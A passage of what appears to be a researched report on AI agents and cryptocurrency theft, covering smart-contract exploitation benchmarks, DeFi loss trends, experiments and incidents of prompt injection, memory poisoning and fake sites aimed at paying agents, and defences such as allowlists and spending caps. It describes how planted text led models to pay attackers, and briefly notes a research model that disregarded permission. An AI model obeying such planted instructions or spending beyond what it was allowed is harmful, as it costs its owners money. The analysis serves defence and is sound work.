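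The amount of money that agents took in simulations of the 2025 thefts doubled about every 1.3 months as new models appeared. Xiao and colleagues prefer this measure to the number of flaws exploited because attackers care about money. But two flaws account for 92% of the total, so much of the growth must have come when models first exploited those two. The share of flaws exploited also rose, from 2% to 56% in a year. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. This conclusion applies at most to flaws in code, since the test left out stolen keys and deceived staff, which caused that year's largest losses.

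A thief also has to find the vulnerable contracts, which costs money. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues therefore ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They chose these from 9.4 million contracts, keeping only tokens with published code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Both models found two new flaws, and exploiting them yielded $3,694 in simulation. Scanning all 2,849 contracts with GPT-5, the cheaper model, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

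The $218 profit is so small that losing 6% of the takings to laundering would have wiped it out, even before counting labour and the risk of arrest. The cost per flaw, $1,738, is more informative because it estimates the break-even value for a thief who has no competitors and doesn't fear punishment. The scan found a flaw in about one contract in 1,400, fairly close to the one in 1,000 assumed in A1's calculation. The scan's cost per flaw and flaw rate are both very uncertain because they rest on two flaws.

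Costs were also falling fast. The newest Claude model needed about 70% less text to produce a successful attack than one released six months earlier. If the whole scan had cost 70% less, it would have made a profit of about $2,660.

Other people were already interested in targets this small. An anonymous white hat rescued the money that one of the flaws had put at risk. A thief exploited the other flaw four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. Nobody has established whether either person used AI.

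### EVMbench and its disputed labels

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of how well agents find, fix and exploit flaws. OpenAI built it with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, using 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. On exploitation, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents were worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives 45.6% as the top score for detection. It also shows that the exploitation score covers only 24 flaws, so each is worth about four percentage points.

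OpenZeppelin (2026) checked the most recent part of the dataset and disputed at least four flaws labelled as high severity, because the attacks described would fail. One attack requires a subtraction to go below zero and wrap around to a huge number, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. All four labels concern code from the payments blockchain Tempo, including two for its implementation of MPP, a protocol agents use to make payments.

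Four wrong labels would change a detection score by only about three percentage points, but OpenZeppelin did not check the whole dataset, so more may be wrong. OpenZeppelin also has a commercial interest because it sells audits and was preparing its own AI tools.

A bigger problem is that models may have seen the answers in training. About 36 of the 40 audits date from before August 2025, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026). To avoid this problem, Peng, Wu and Zhou tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after all the models were released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the five could turn any of the 22 into a profitable attack.

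This result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that thieves had attacked after its knowledge cutoff. The difference is probably mainly because the agents in SCONE-bench had more help. They started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, details of the contract's balances, a tool for finding the best trades and eight tries at each contract. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather this information and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves.

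Real thieves can use flash loans and build their own tools, so a success rate of zero probably understates what a skilled person could do with the same models. In the original EVMbench study, which Peng and colleagues cite, hints from people raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

### Results for newer models

All of these scores are now old. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, dates from June and draws on 541 past thefts. It uses 200 of them to test exploitation, scoring an agent's profit as a share of what the real thief made, capped at 100%. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7% at $2.39 per contract, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 42.3% at $4.45. The older GPT-5.2 averaged 17.5%.

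These scores measure skill at writing attacks more than skill at finding flaws, because the agents are told which function is vulnerable and what type of flaw it has. When GPT-5.5 had to find the flaws without this information, it scored 37.5% at a cost of $1.30 per contract. Many of the thefts also happened before the models were trained, so memory may have helped.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 36.6% on exploitation for only 37 cents per contract. DeepSeek usually publishes its models for anyone to download. A thief who runs a downloaded model doesn't depend on a company that could notice the attack and close the account.

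Agents were much worse at repairing contracts. GPT-5.5 wrote a successful patch in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the original attack in 98.9% of cases, but its patches let legitimate users carry on as before in only 1.1%. Of the 541 contracts, 388 (72%) were not upgradeable, so their owners could not have installed a patch. They would have needed a pause function or some way to move the money.

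The best models of December 2026 are probably better than GPT-5.5 at attacking smart contracts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, though this is not a score for smart contracts.

### Is all of DeFi unsafe?

On 26 May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin who had left the company several years earlier, wrote that all of DeFi was unsafe. According to The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026), he was advising friends and family to withdraw even from long-established protocols such as Aave, MakerDAO and Compound. He argued that coding agents had become "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and that defenders must fix every bug, while a thief needs only one. The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe* reports that OpenZeppelin distanced itself from the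 warning and called the threat real but manageable.

Nine days later, Immunefi announced that DeFi was "getting safer", citing a 74% fall in annual losses between 2022 and 2025. Its chief executive, Mitchell Amador, told The Block that AI lowers the barrier for attackers but helps defenders more, because good tools make it easier to monitor, sort reports and test unusual cases.

The losses of 2026 don't settle the argument. Thieves took nearly $630 million from DeFi protocols in April, the month before Aráoz's warning. About $578 million of that came from Drift and KelpDAO, in thefts that did not exploit flaws in their code. SolanaFloor's *All of DeFi is Unsafe* reports that losses then fell by 93% to $44 million in May and credits more careful security. But April's other losses came to only about $52 million, and The Block counted 25 thefts in the first weeks of May, compared with 27 in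 all of April. Immunefi's data stop at the end of 2025, before losses rose again.

The number of thefts is a better test of whether attacks have become cheaper, because one huge theft can't distort it. The security company PeckShield counted 16 hacks in January, 15 in February and 20 in March. It counted around 40 in each of the next three months and a record 50 in August, according to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*. August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's. Excluding phishing, other trackers also found more thefts in the first half of 2026, though they disagree about how large the increase was.

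Aráoz therefore seems to have been right that attacks were becoming more common. The Block's article on Immunefi's findings also reported a rising number of incidents. But the evidence doesn't support a warning about all of DeFi. A rise in small thefts is weak evidence about protocols that many specialists have examined for years, although the Balancer theft shows that such protocols can still have serious flaws. Amador's argument also doesn't cover contracts that no longer have any defenders for AI to help.

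### Thefts from old contracts

Many old contracts still hold money although their developers have moved on. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that security specialists consider these the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Gabi Urrutia of the security company Halborn said that AI can cause more damage without inventing new kinds of attack, because it can find old kinds of flaw faster and in more places. Thieves once concentrated on valuable targets, but according to DL News they now search for flaws even where they could take only a few hundred dollars.

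The largest suspected case is Truebit, a protocol that lost about $26 million in January 2026. A pricing flaw in a contract more than five years old let the thief create tokens at almost no cost and sell them back for ether. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports that the thief had carried out a smaller attack days earlier, which suggests a systematic search.

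Truebit is one of four thefts that Chainalysis examined because the developers had not published the contracts' source code. The others were from Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture Finance ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million). Keeping the source code unpublished used to give some protection, because a thief had to work out what the contract did from its compiled code. AI makes this much easier. But thieves still make most of their money from contracts with published code. MEXC puts losses from those contracts at more than $1 billion, while the four thefts total only about $37 million.

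Code that is hard to understand may also deter thieves less than it used to. zkSecurity, which sells audits and an AI auditing tool, argues that few thieves used to bother with systems based on advanced cryptography, because these systems took weeks to understand and often held less money than simpler contracts. The first known exploits of live systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the underlying data, happened in 2026. In one of the first two cases, white hats rescued about $1.5 million, and in the other a thief took 5 ether. The setup of both systems had been finished incorrectly, a mistake that zkSecurity says an AI model would find if given a very simple request. In June, two thefts within a few days each took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a service its developers had already retired.

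None of these cases proves that a thief used AI. Stephen Ajayi of the security company Hacken told DL News that attackers now probe thousands of contracts within minutes and make identical attempts on many at once. This shows automation, but an ordinary script can do the same. Thefts from old contracts are also weak evidence of AI use on their own, because the number of old contracts grows every year and such thefts would become more common even if attackers' methods stayed the same.

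### What would show that AI is the cause

A thief's computer, a confession or a model provider's records would be direct evidence if they showed that an AI system had found the flaw or written the attack. Ajayi wants standard logs of what agents do, so that investigators can trace the agents' part in an attack. Such logs would help less against thieves who run downloaded models on their own machines.

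Researchers could also look for patterns that AI would produce and other explanations would not. They could calculate what share of contracts of the same age and balance thieves rob each year. If that share rose among contracts whose code had not changed, a growing stock of old contracts could not explain the rise. A fall in the smallest amounts that thieves bother to steal would also fit cheaper searches, provided that trackers had not become better at noticing small thefts.

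Model release dates allow a more specific test of whether AI is driving the increase in thefts. For each recent theft, researchers could test whether the models publicly available at the time could exploit the flaw behind it, and whether the previous generation could. If AI is driving the increase, thefts should rise most among flaws that the newest models could exploit but the previous generation could not. Thefts that used stolen keys, or flaws that even old models could exploit, should increase less. SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench already contain much of what such a study would need, but nobody appears to have done it. Cheaper AI-assisted search probably caused part of the increase in 2026, but its share is unknown.

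## Experiments in which AI agents holding money are attacked

AI agents that hold money run on the same kinds of model that can find flaws in smart contracts. Researchers test how easily a stranger can rob such an agent by giving it a wallet or a shopping account, usually with no real money, and planting misleading text where the agent will read it.

### False memories in ElizaOS

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) describes an attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. Agents built with it managed over $25 million at the time. The researchers gave their own agent an Ethereum wallet and an account on X, then asked it for money in a reply to one of its posts. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real funds. ElizaOS hid the wallet's private key from the language model, but this did not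 prevent the attack because the model could still make payments through the wallet software.

The researchers stopped this attack by marking text from outside as data and telling the model not to obey anything in it. The same defence failed when they attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept conversations from every user and platform in one database and gave the model past entries with each new request. After the researchers planted a false entry through the chat service Discord, a different user made an ordinary transfer request on X. The request contained no sign of an attack, and the agent redirected the transfer to the attacker's address.

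Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, and ran it on four models from 2024 and early 2025. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories worked about 55% of the time. Telling the models to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction helped much more against ordinary injection than against false memories.

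The researchers put the false memories directly into the model's input, so the 55% measures how often an attack succeeds once the memory is corrupt. A thief would first have to corrupt the memory. If that worked on one agent in five, the overall success rate would be about 11%.

Retraining worked better than instructions. After the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples that included false memories, successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 to 2, and the model became slightly better at ordinary tasks. However, the tests used simple one-step tasks and attacks from the existing benchmark, whereas a thief could write new attacks to get past the training.

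These models are now old, but the problem with memory remains. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory, and that agents which store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. In *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark published in November 2026, poisoned entries affected every memory system tested. Graphiti was the least affected with all four models, while two other systems were consistently among the worst. An owner may therefore be able to make an agent safer by changing how it stores memories, without changing the model.

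### Tests of shopping and payment agents

In tests from 2026, success rates range from well under 1% to 100%, largely because researchers define success differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, planted text in the reviews and product details of a simulated online shop. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tried a similar attack on a shopping agent that used Google's payment protocol, AP2. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack several kinds of agent. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks from a contest with $6,500 in prizes and replayed them against a payment agent in a simulated bank.

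| Test | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | The agent carries out the planted goal | 42% to 69% |
| AP2 shopping agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The attacker's product ranks first | 10 of 10 trials |
| Public competition | 13 models | The agent does something harmful and hides it | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Simulated bank | 14 models | Money goes to a forbidden recipient | 0.18% (140 of 76,842) |

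The attacks in the simulated shop had many goals besides theft, such as distorting ratings or exposing personal details. Attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded about half the time but disrupted the shopper's task in fewer than a fifth of runs, so a shopper who only checked that an order had gone through would often miss the attack. The study used two models from 2025 and tested no defences, so attacks may succeed less often against a current, well-protected agent.

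In the AP2 test, the signed mandates that record the user's consent remained valid even though planted text had changed the product ranking. A person still had to approve the basket, so ranking first did not guarantee a sale. The same manipulation would matter more in purchases with no human present. The test used a single shopping request, and ten trials are too few to conclude that the attack always works.

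About 3% of attacks in the public competition succeeded, and no model resisted every attack. The attackers could see the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger normally can't see. A model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general ability, so switching to a more capable model may not make an agent safer.

The rate in the simulated bank was low overall but varied widely between attacks. Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, and only 24 of the 790 contest sessions produced an attack that worked. One type of deception, forged evidence that a check had already approved the recipient, worked on seven models and accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments.

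Some attacks on agents' payments don't need to deceive a model, because they exploit flaws in the payment protocol that a better model would not fix. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes five tested attacks on x402, which leave either a seller unpaid or a buyer without the service they paid for.

### Two Claude models and a fake bridge

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested whether a rule check outside the model could stop attacks that the model missed. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each carried out ten wallet tasks, making 20 episodes in total. Six of the ten tasks contained planted instructions:

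| Planted request | Claude Opus | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a fake invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Trade in a fake pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Pay an extra fee | Traded without paying it | Declined the whole task |
| Claim a fake token giveaway | Declined | Tried, but a safety filter blocked it |
| Give away ownership of a vault | Declined | Tried, but a safety filter blocked it |
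| Deposit money in a fake bridge | Proposed it, but the rule check refused | Proposed it, but the rule check refused |

The model resisted in 8 of the 12 episodes with planted instructions. The safety filter was part of the software that ran the agent, not part of Ghosh's rule check. The account of Haiku's two attempts comes from the agent's own report.

The fake bridge deceived both models because a deposit there looked just like a deposit in a real one. The rule check refused the deposit without recognizing the fraud. It refused because money would leave the wallet and nothing of value would come back, and it would refuse a deposit in a real bridge for the same reason unless the owner had approved that bridge in advance.

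This is a very small experiment. Ghosh tested each model only once on each planted request, and both models come from the same company. Ghosh also told the agents, truthfully, that they were on a test network. This may have made them more careful than in ordinary use, although they might also have taken more risks knowing the money wasn't real.

### Demonstrated and conjectured threats

Mao and colleagues list 12 routes by which a weakness in one part of an agent's system can cause harm in another. They rank some as immediate risks and others as speculative:

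| Mao and colleagues' assessment | Route |
|---|---|
| Most immediate | Planted text triggers a payment |
| Most immediate | A tool gives the agent false data, which leads to a bad decision |
| Most immediate | A tool alters a payment after the agent has decided on it |
| Most immediate | A tampered plug-in or other component alters transactions |
| Slow and hard to detect | Small errors in a price feed gradually distort a portfolio |
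| Slow and hard to detect | Agents split payments to stay below money-laundering thresholds |
| Slow and hard to detect, with limited evidence | Dishonest evaluators release money held in escrow |
| Speculative | A hidden backdoor in the model defeats a spending check |
| Speculative | Gaps in regulation make laundering easier |
| Not ranked | Planted text makes the agent misuse its private key |
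| Not ranked | A counterparty exploits the model's biases in a negotiation |
| Not ranked | Fake identities build up trust and then manipulate a market |

Mao and colleagues cite at least one work as direct support for every route. They define direct support as a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment, but they apply the label loosely. For dishonest evaluators, the direct support they cite is a commerce protocol and a draft Ethereum standard, which describe how escrow should work but give no evidence of an attack on it.

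The evidence for the first route is much stronger, since Patlan and colleagues used planted text to obtain a real payment. The payment and shopping tests described above did not cover tampered plug-ins or tools that alter a payment after the agent's decision, though Mao and colleagues consider both among the most immediate routes. Making the model more resistant would not help if the change happens after it has decided, but a check on the final transaction could still catch a changed recipient.

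### Why success rates don't predict thefts

A benchmark usually gives every attack equal weight, but a thief would choose the attack that works best. In the simulated bank, the average success rate was 0.18%, but the forged-evidence attacks worked about 15% of the time on the seven susceptible models when Uchibeke replayed the attackers' full conversations. Suppose each agent holds $200 and a thief can cash out 60% of the takings. An attempt would bring in about 22 cents at the average rate and about $18 at 15%, so a thief with no fear of punishment could afford to spend far more on each forged-evidence attempt.

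Uchibeke took attacks that contestants had written for one live agent and replayed them unchanged on other models. No attack produced a forbidden payment on more than five of the 14 models. This is weak evidence that changing models protects an owner, because a real thief could rewrite a failed attack for the new model. In the public competition, where people could keep trying, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

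On the other hand, an agent may be more likely to encounter the planted text in a test than in ordinary use. Wang, Li and colleagues found that one kind of attack succeeded in 97% of runs when the agent started at the planted text, but in 71% when it had to complete the whole shopping task. In ordinary use, a thief may not know which pages an agent will visit or whether the agent holds any money.

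None of these tests measures a thief's profit. Ghosh recorded the attacker's gains in a separate set of scripted attacks, but also chose the wallet's balance, about $1.85 million. A real thief would also have to find wallets worth attacking, write the attacks and turn the stolen funds into spendable money before someone froze them. The tests help estimate *p*, the chance of success in the break-even model, but are of little use for estimating the other terms.

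### Limits outside the model

Instructions and training make a model less likely to propose a bad payment. Limits outside the model work even if it does propose one, provided that the agent can't change or bypass them. Ghosh compared several such limits in 260 scripted scenarios, where the agent proposed fixed transactions and no model's judgement was involved:

| Protection | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios allowed | Attacker's total gain |
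|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and rule check before signing | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $855,000 |
| The same check, plus limits enforced during the transaction | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $42,000 |

The check before signing simulates the transaction and tests its effects against the owner's rules. It failed in all 50 scenarios where the attacker changed something on the blockchain between the check and the transaction. In the full system, the wallet also cancels the transaction if the actual result falls outside the approved limits. Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, so the result of 131 out of 140 does not show how well the system would work against real thieves.

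Ghosh also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer of proposed transactions, using 60 of the harmful scenarios. The reviewer prevented 58% of them, compared with 93% for the full system. It approved one attack in all five cases when given the simulated result, but in only two without it, because the simulation had run before the attacker made the change. However, the reviewer flagged some risky trades before anything had gone wrong, which the rule check could not do. An AI reviewer may therefore be a useful addition to fixed limits but a poor replacement for them.

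#### Allowlists

An allowlist restricts an agent to approved recipients or contracts. In Uchibeke's simulated bank, an external check allowed no forbidden payments in 69,297 attempts, while 25,370 attempts led to permitted payments. The check refused any recipient who was not on the list, so the result confirms that the software enforced the rule but does not show that the rule was a good one. Uchibeke's company develops the check.

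An allowlist doesn't check whether a payment to an approved recipient is sensible, so an agent can still buy a product promoted by planted text if an approved shop sells it. Patlan and colleagues also point out that allowlists are impractical for users who often pay new addresses, and that they fail if an attacker can edit the list. Allowlists are probably best suited to agents with a few regular suppliers.

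#### Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much of an agent's balance is at risk. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that without one, an agent may pay whatever a server charges, whether the price is a mistake or an attack. The paper proposes limits on each payment and on each day's total. If an agent has $10,000 but can spend only $50 a day, and its owner checks the account once a week, a thief can take at most $350 before the owner can notice.

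A cap on total losses limited the damage in the nine harmful scenarios that Ghosh's full system did not prevent. Each scenario consisted of many small losses that were acceptable on their own. A budget of $5,000 per session held the attacker's gain to at most $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without protection. But the budget resets with each session, so an attacker could take more over several sessions.

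Tight caps also hinder legitimate activity. In a simulation of 200 ordinary transactions, Ghosh's budget blocked nine because normal trading costs had used it up. Mao and colleagues note that limits enforced by a smart contract are hard to tamper with, but that each change to them requires another blockchain transaction and a fee.

Caps on individual agents deter an attack less when it works on many agents. A thief who could take $50 from each of 10,000 agents would make $500,000 before cash-out losses. A wallet provider could limit or pause payments across all its agents when many of them suddenly start paying the same new recipient.

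#### Approval of large payments

Requiring a second approval for large payments can stop a theft that the agent would have allowed. The second approver could be another AI agent, but Mao and colleagues warn that one attack might deceive every approver that runs on the same model. Bybit's signers failed together in a similar way when they all relied on one falsified page.

A person is a more independent approver, though too many requests would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Owners should give their approval on a device the agent can't use, because spending caps do not always hold. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that 5 of 10 models paid an impostor from a real agent wallet with a cap, although newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models largely resisted. Owners should also use the separate device to approve any increase in the cap or addition to the allowlist.

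## Reported thefts and attempted thefts from AI agents

Thieves have also tried to rob AI agents outside the laboratory, but there are few public reports of successful thefts. In the largest well-documented case of a stranger's text causing an agent to pay, the attacker took tokens worth about $174,000. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance also involved an AI tool, but Binance has not said that the tool could spend money itself.

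The failures differ from case to case. Sometimes an outsider persuades a model to pay, and sometimes thieves break into the software around a model or steal the credentials that control it. An agent can also lose or take money without an attacker.

| Incident | Date | What failed | Amount | Money returned | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | November 2024 | The model, in a public game | about $47,000 | Not applicable, since the winner earned it | Public record of the game |
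| AIXBT | March 2025 | The agent's control panel | about $106,000 | Not known | Operator's statement and blockchain record |
| Lobstar Wilde | February 2026 | The agent's own judgement | up to $450,000 on paper | Not known | Blockchain record and public posts |
| Grok and Bankr | May 2026 | A payment bot that trusted a model's post | $155,000 to $200,000 | about 80% | Blockchain record and developer's statement |
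| OpenAI research model | June 2026 | The agent's respect for permission | Test tokens of little value | Not known | OpenAI's report |
| Fake software documentation | Reported July 2026 | 4 of 26 models, in a test | $3 per payment | No confirmed victim | Security company's report |
| Binance | October 2026 | Staff computers and credentials | about $6.3 billion | $28 million by early December | Binance's report and US authorities |

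### Persuading a model to pay

Freysa was a game, so its outcome was not a theft. Its developers gave an AI agent a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to pay anyone. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to get the money, and much of what they paid went into the pot. The player who sent the 482nd message won by misleading the model into treating its function for sending money as one for receiving it.

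The game's failed attempts are public as well as the successful one, which is unusual. But one success in 482 messages is a poor estimate of an attacker's chances against another agent. Players could learn from earlier messages, and the agent had no legitimate reason to pay anyone, which should have made it easier to protect than an agent that pays suppliers every day.

In May 2026, an attacker stole cryptocurrency from the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet was created by Bankr, a service that lets people send and trade cryptocurrency by writing posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker first found a Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet, which seems to have expanded the wallet's ability to make transfers. BeInCrypto's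 *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says that the attacker had put the token there as a gift.

The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot and included a request to send tokens. The bot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a token traded on the Base blockchain. The transfer is recorded on the blockchain, but the original message is harder to verify because it was deleted before CryptoSlate could examine it. The AI Incident Database also lists the theft, but its entry draws on two news reports, so it adds little independent confirmation.

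Grok may not have done anything wrong. Translating a puzzle is ordinary work for a chatbot, and the translation became dangerous only because Bankr's software accepted it as a payment order. A model better at refusing suspicious payments might not have helped, since Grok may have had no way to tell that its reply would trigger a payment.

Bankr's developers had foreseen this problem and made an earlier version of their agent ignore replies from Grok, but they left out that protection when they rewrote the software. A security review of the earlier version would have found the protection but would not have covered the version that failed. Audits of DeFi protocols are limited in the same way.

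Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok, and it also lets owners turn off payments triggered by replies on X. The block closes one route of attack. An allowlist of recipients or a spending limit would have reduced the loss whatever text the attacker used. Bankr's documentation describes recipient allowlists, according to CryptoSlate. But Bankr's founder says nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so probably no one had a reason to set up an allowlist.

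The attacker returned about 80% of the money, and the token's community was still discussing the rest when the two articles appeared. The DRB Task Force, a group representing that community, says he offered to return the money only after its members had obtained his personal details. If so, the case resembles the negotiated returns in DeFi in which thieves feared being identified. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker had already moved and sold the tokens, so it is less likely that he returned most of the proceeds because he had trouble cashing out.

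### Two campaigns aimed at agents

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two live campaigns. Unlike the Bankr attacker, who chose one wallet, these attackers left text on websites and waited for agents to find it.

The first used a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when an agent or a person looked for help with an error. Hidden text and data meant for search engines presented buying a $3 licence key as the normal way to fix the error. The site accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether and produced a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment.

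Zscaler traced similar sites through ten code repositories belonging to the same attacker. Their names suggest tasks that people might give an agent, such as booking restaurants, watching for new trainers to go on sale and applying for visas.

The second campaign used a fake site that imitated DeBank, a service people use to track their DeFi investments, and did not ask for a payment. Hidden text instructed AI models to treat the site as the official one and rank it first in their answers. An agent that followed these instructions could send its user to the fake site. Zscaler does not report what the site did to visitors or whether anyone lost money there.

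#### How 26 models responded

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models, using no real money. Four models paid in the payment scam test: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler gives one result for each model, so a model that refused might pay another time.

Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. This probably made little difference for a $3 payment, because any limit loose enough for useful work would allow it. Leaving out an allowlist or a request for the user's approval would have mattered more.

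In the test of the fake DeBank site, the result depended on what else the model could see:

| Information given to the model | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official site | None |
| The fake site and other sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

This suggests that a simple defence is to give agents that handle money the correct addresses of the services they use, instead of letting them search. It would have helped less with the payment scam, because the agent was looking for software it had not used before.

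Zscaler's results are evidence of what could happen, although Zscaler describes them as evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the payments took place in a test. The attacker's Ethereum address had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, and Zscaler suggests that this money came from earlier attacks. Zscaler does not identify any agent that paid outside the test.

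#### Why ask for $3?

A low price helps the attacker because it is plausible for a software licence, it fits under most spending limits, and an owner who notices it may not bother to complain. This kind of deception puts at risk only the largest price that the model will accept as normal, so an agent with $10,000 might lose no more than one with $10.

However, the attacker needs many victims. If 4 in 26 agents that read the page paid $3, each reading would bring in about 46 cents on average. To take $1,000, the attacker would need to reach more than 2,000 agents that can pay. If only one visiting agent in 100 could pay, that would mean over 200,000 visits. Agents that can pay still seem to be rare, judging by Hodge's low estimate of their x402 spending, although the scam used other payment methods.

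Given these figures, payments from agents alone probably would not have justified much work. But the website also showed the payment options to human developers. Once an attacker has built a scam for people, adding hidden text for agents takes almost no extra work, so even a few $3 payments would be worthwhile. This seems the best explanation for the price, so the campaign is weak evidence that agents have become profitable targets in their own right.

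The attacker may also have been testing which agents would pay, planning to ask for more money later. Zscaler's evidence cannot rule this out. A later price increase on the same sites would support this explanation.

### Breaking into the software around an agent

A thief who controls an agent's software can steal its money without deceiving its model. In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X, sent about 55 ether to a stranger. Its operator said that an attacker had got into the control panel and queued replies that ordered the transfer, though many people had at first assumed that someone had tricked the model. In that case, training the model to resist deception would not have helped, but a limit enforced by the wallet could have reduced the loss.

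Attackers have also targeted OpenClaw users through add-ons, which extend what an agent can do. In early 2026, the security company Koi Security found more than 300 malicious add-ons in a public directory for OpenClaw. Most tried to install programs that steal passwords and wallet keys from the owner's computer. Koi counted add-ons rather than thefts, and it is unclear how much money anyone lost.

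A fake agent can serve the same purpose. In *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that HP caught a campaign between April and June in which a website offered an AI agent that would trade around the clock. The download instead replaced the wallet in the victim's browser with a copy that sent the password to the attacker. This was a conventional theft that targeted people who wanted an AI agent.

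#### The Binance theft

The Binance theft was far larger than any of these, and the attackers spent about five months preparing it. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the exchange's own report, which gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a tampered tool. Binance replaces the computer, but the attackers have learned who works on the wallets |
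| September | A second engineer interviews for a job at a company that does not exist and downloads malicious code |
| 20 October | Working from the infected computer, and with the help of one of Binance's own AI tools, the attackers take over the systems of two developers on the wallet team |
| 29 October | They use one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft |

The attackers took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other assets. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions. The last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. As in the Bybit theft, the attackers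 got a working approval system to approve fraudulent transactions.

Accounts differ on what the AI tool did. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets. Reuters reports only that the tool helped the attackers control the developers' systems nine days before the theft. Neither account explains whether the attackers deceived the tool's model or simply used the access of an employee whose computer they controlled.

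Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The other steps were a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad, and Segal said that "none of it required a model." Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it could benefit from attention to fake interviews. But Segal said that nobody could offer a reliable way to spot a fake employer and recommended running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, which doesn't require Cybore's product.

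Segal's argument seems right about the steps for which Binance gave details, but it leaves open how much the AI tool mattered. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the other two without the tool, though more slowly or with a greater chance of detection. But if the tool had unusually broad access, it could have made the rest of the attack possible.

In both cases the attackers valued the tool for what it could access, not for any balance it held. A company estimating the funds at risk from an AI agent should therefore count the systems the agent can access as well as the money in its wallet.

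#### What Binance got back

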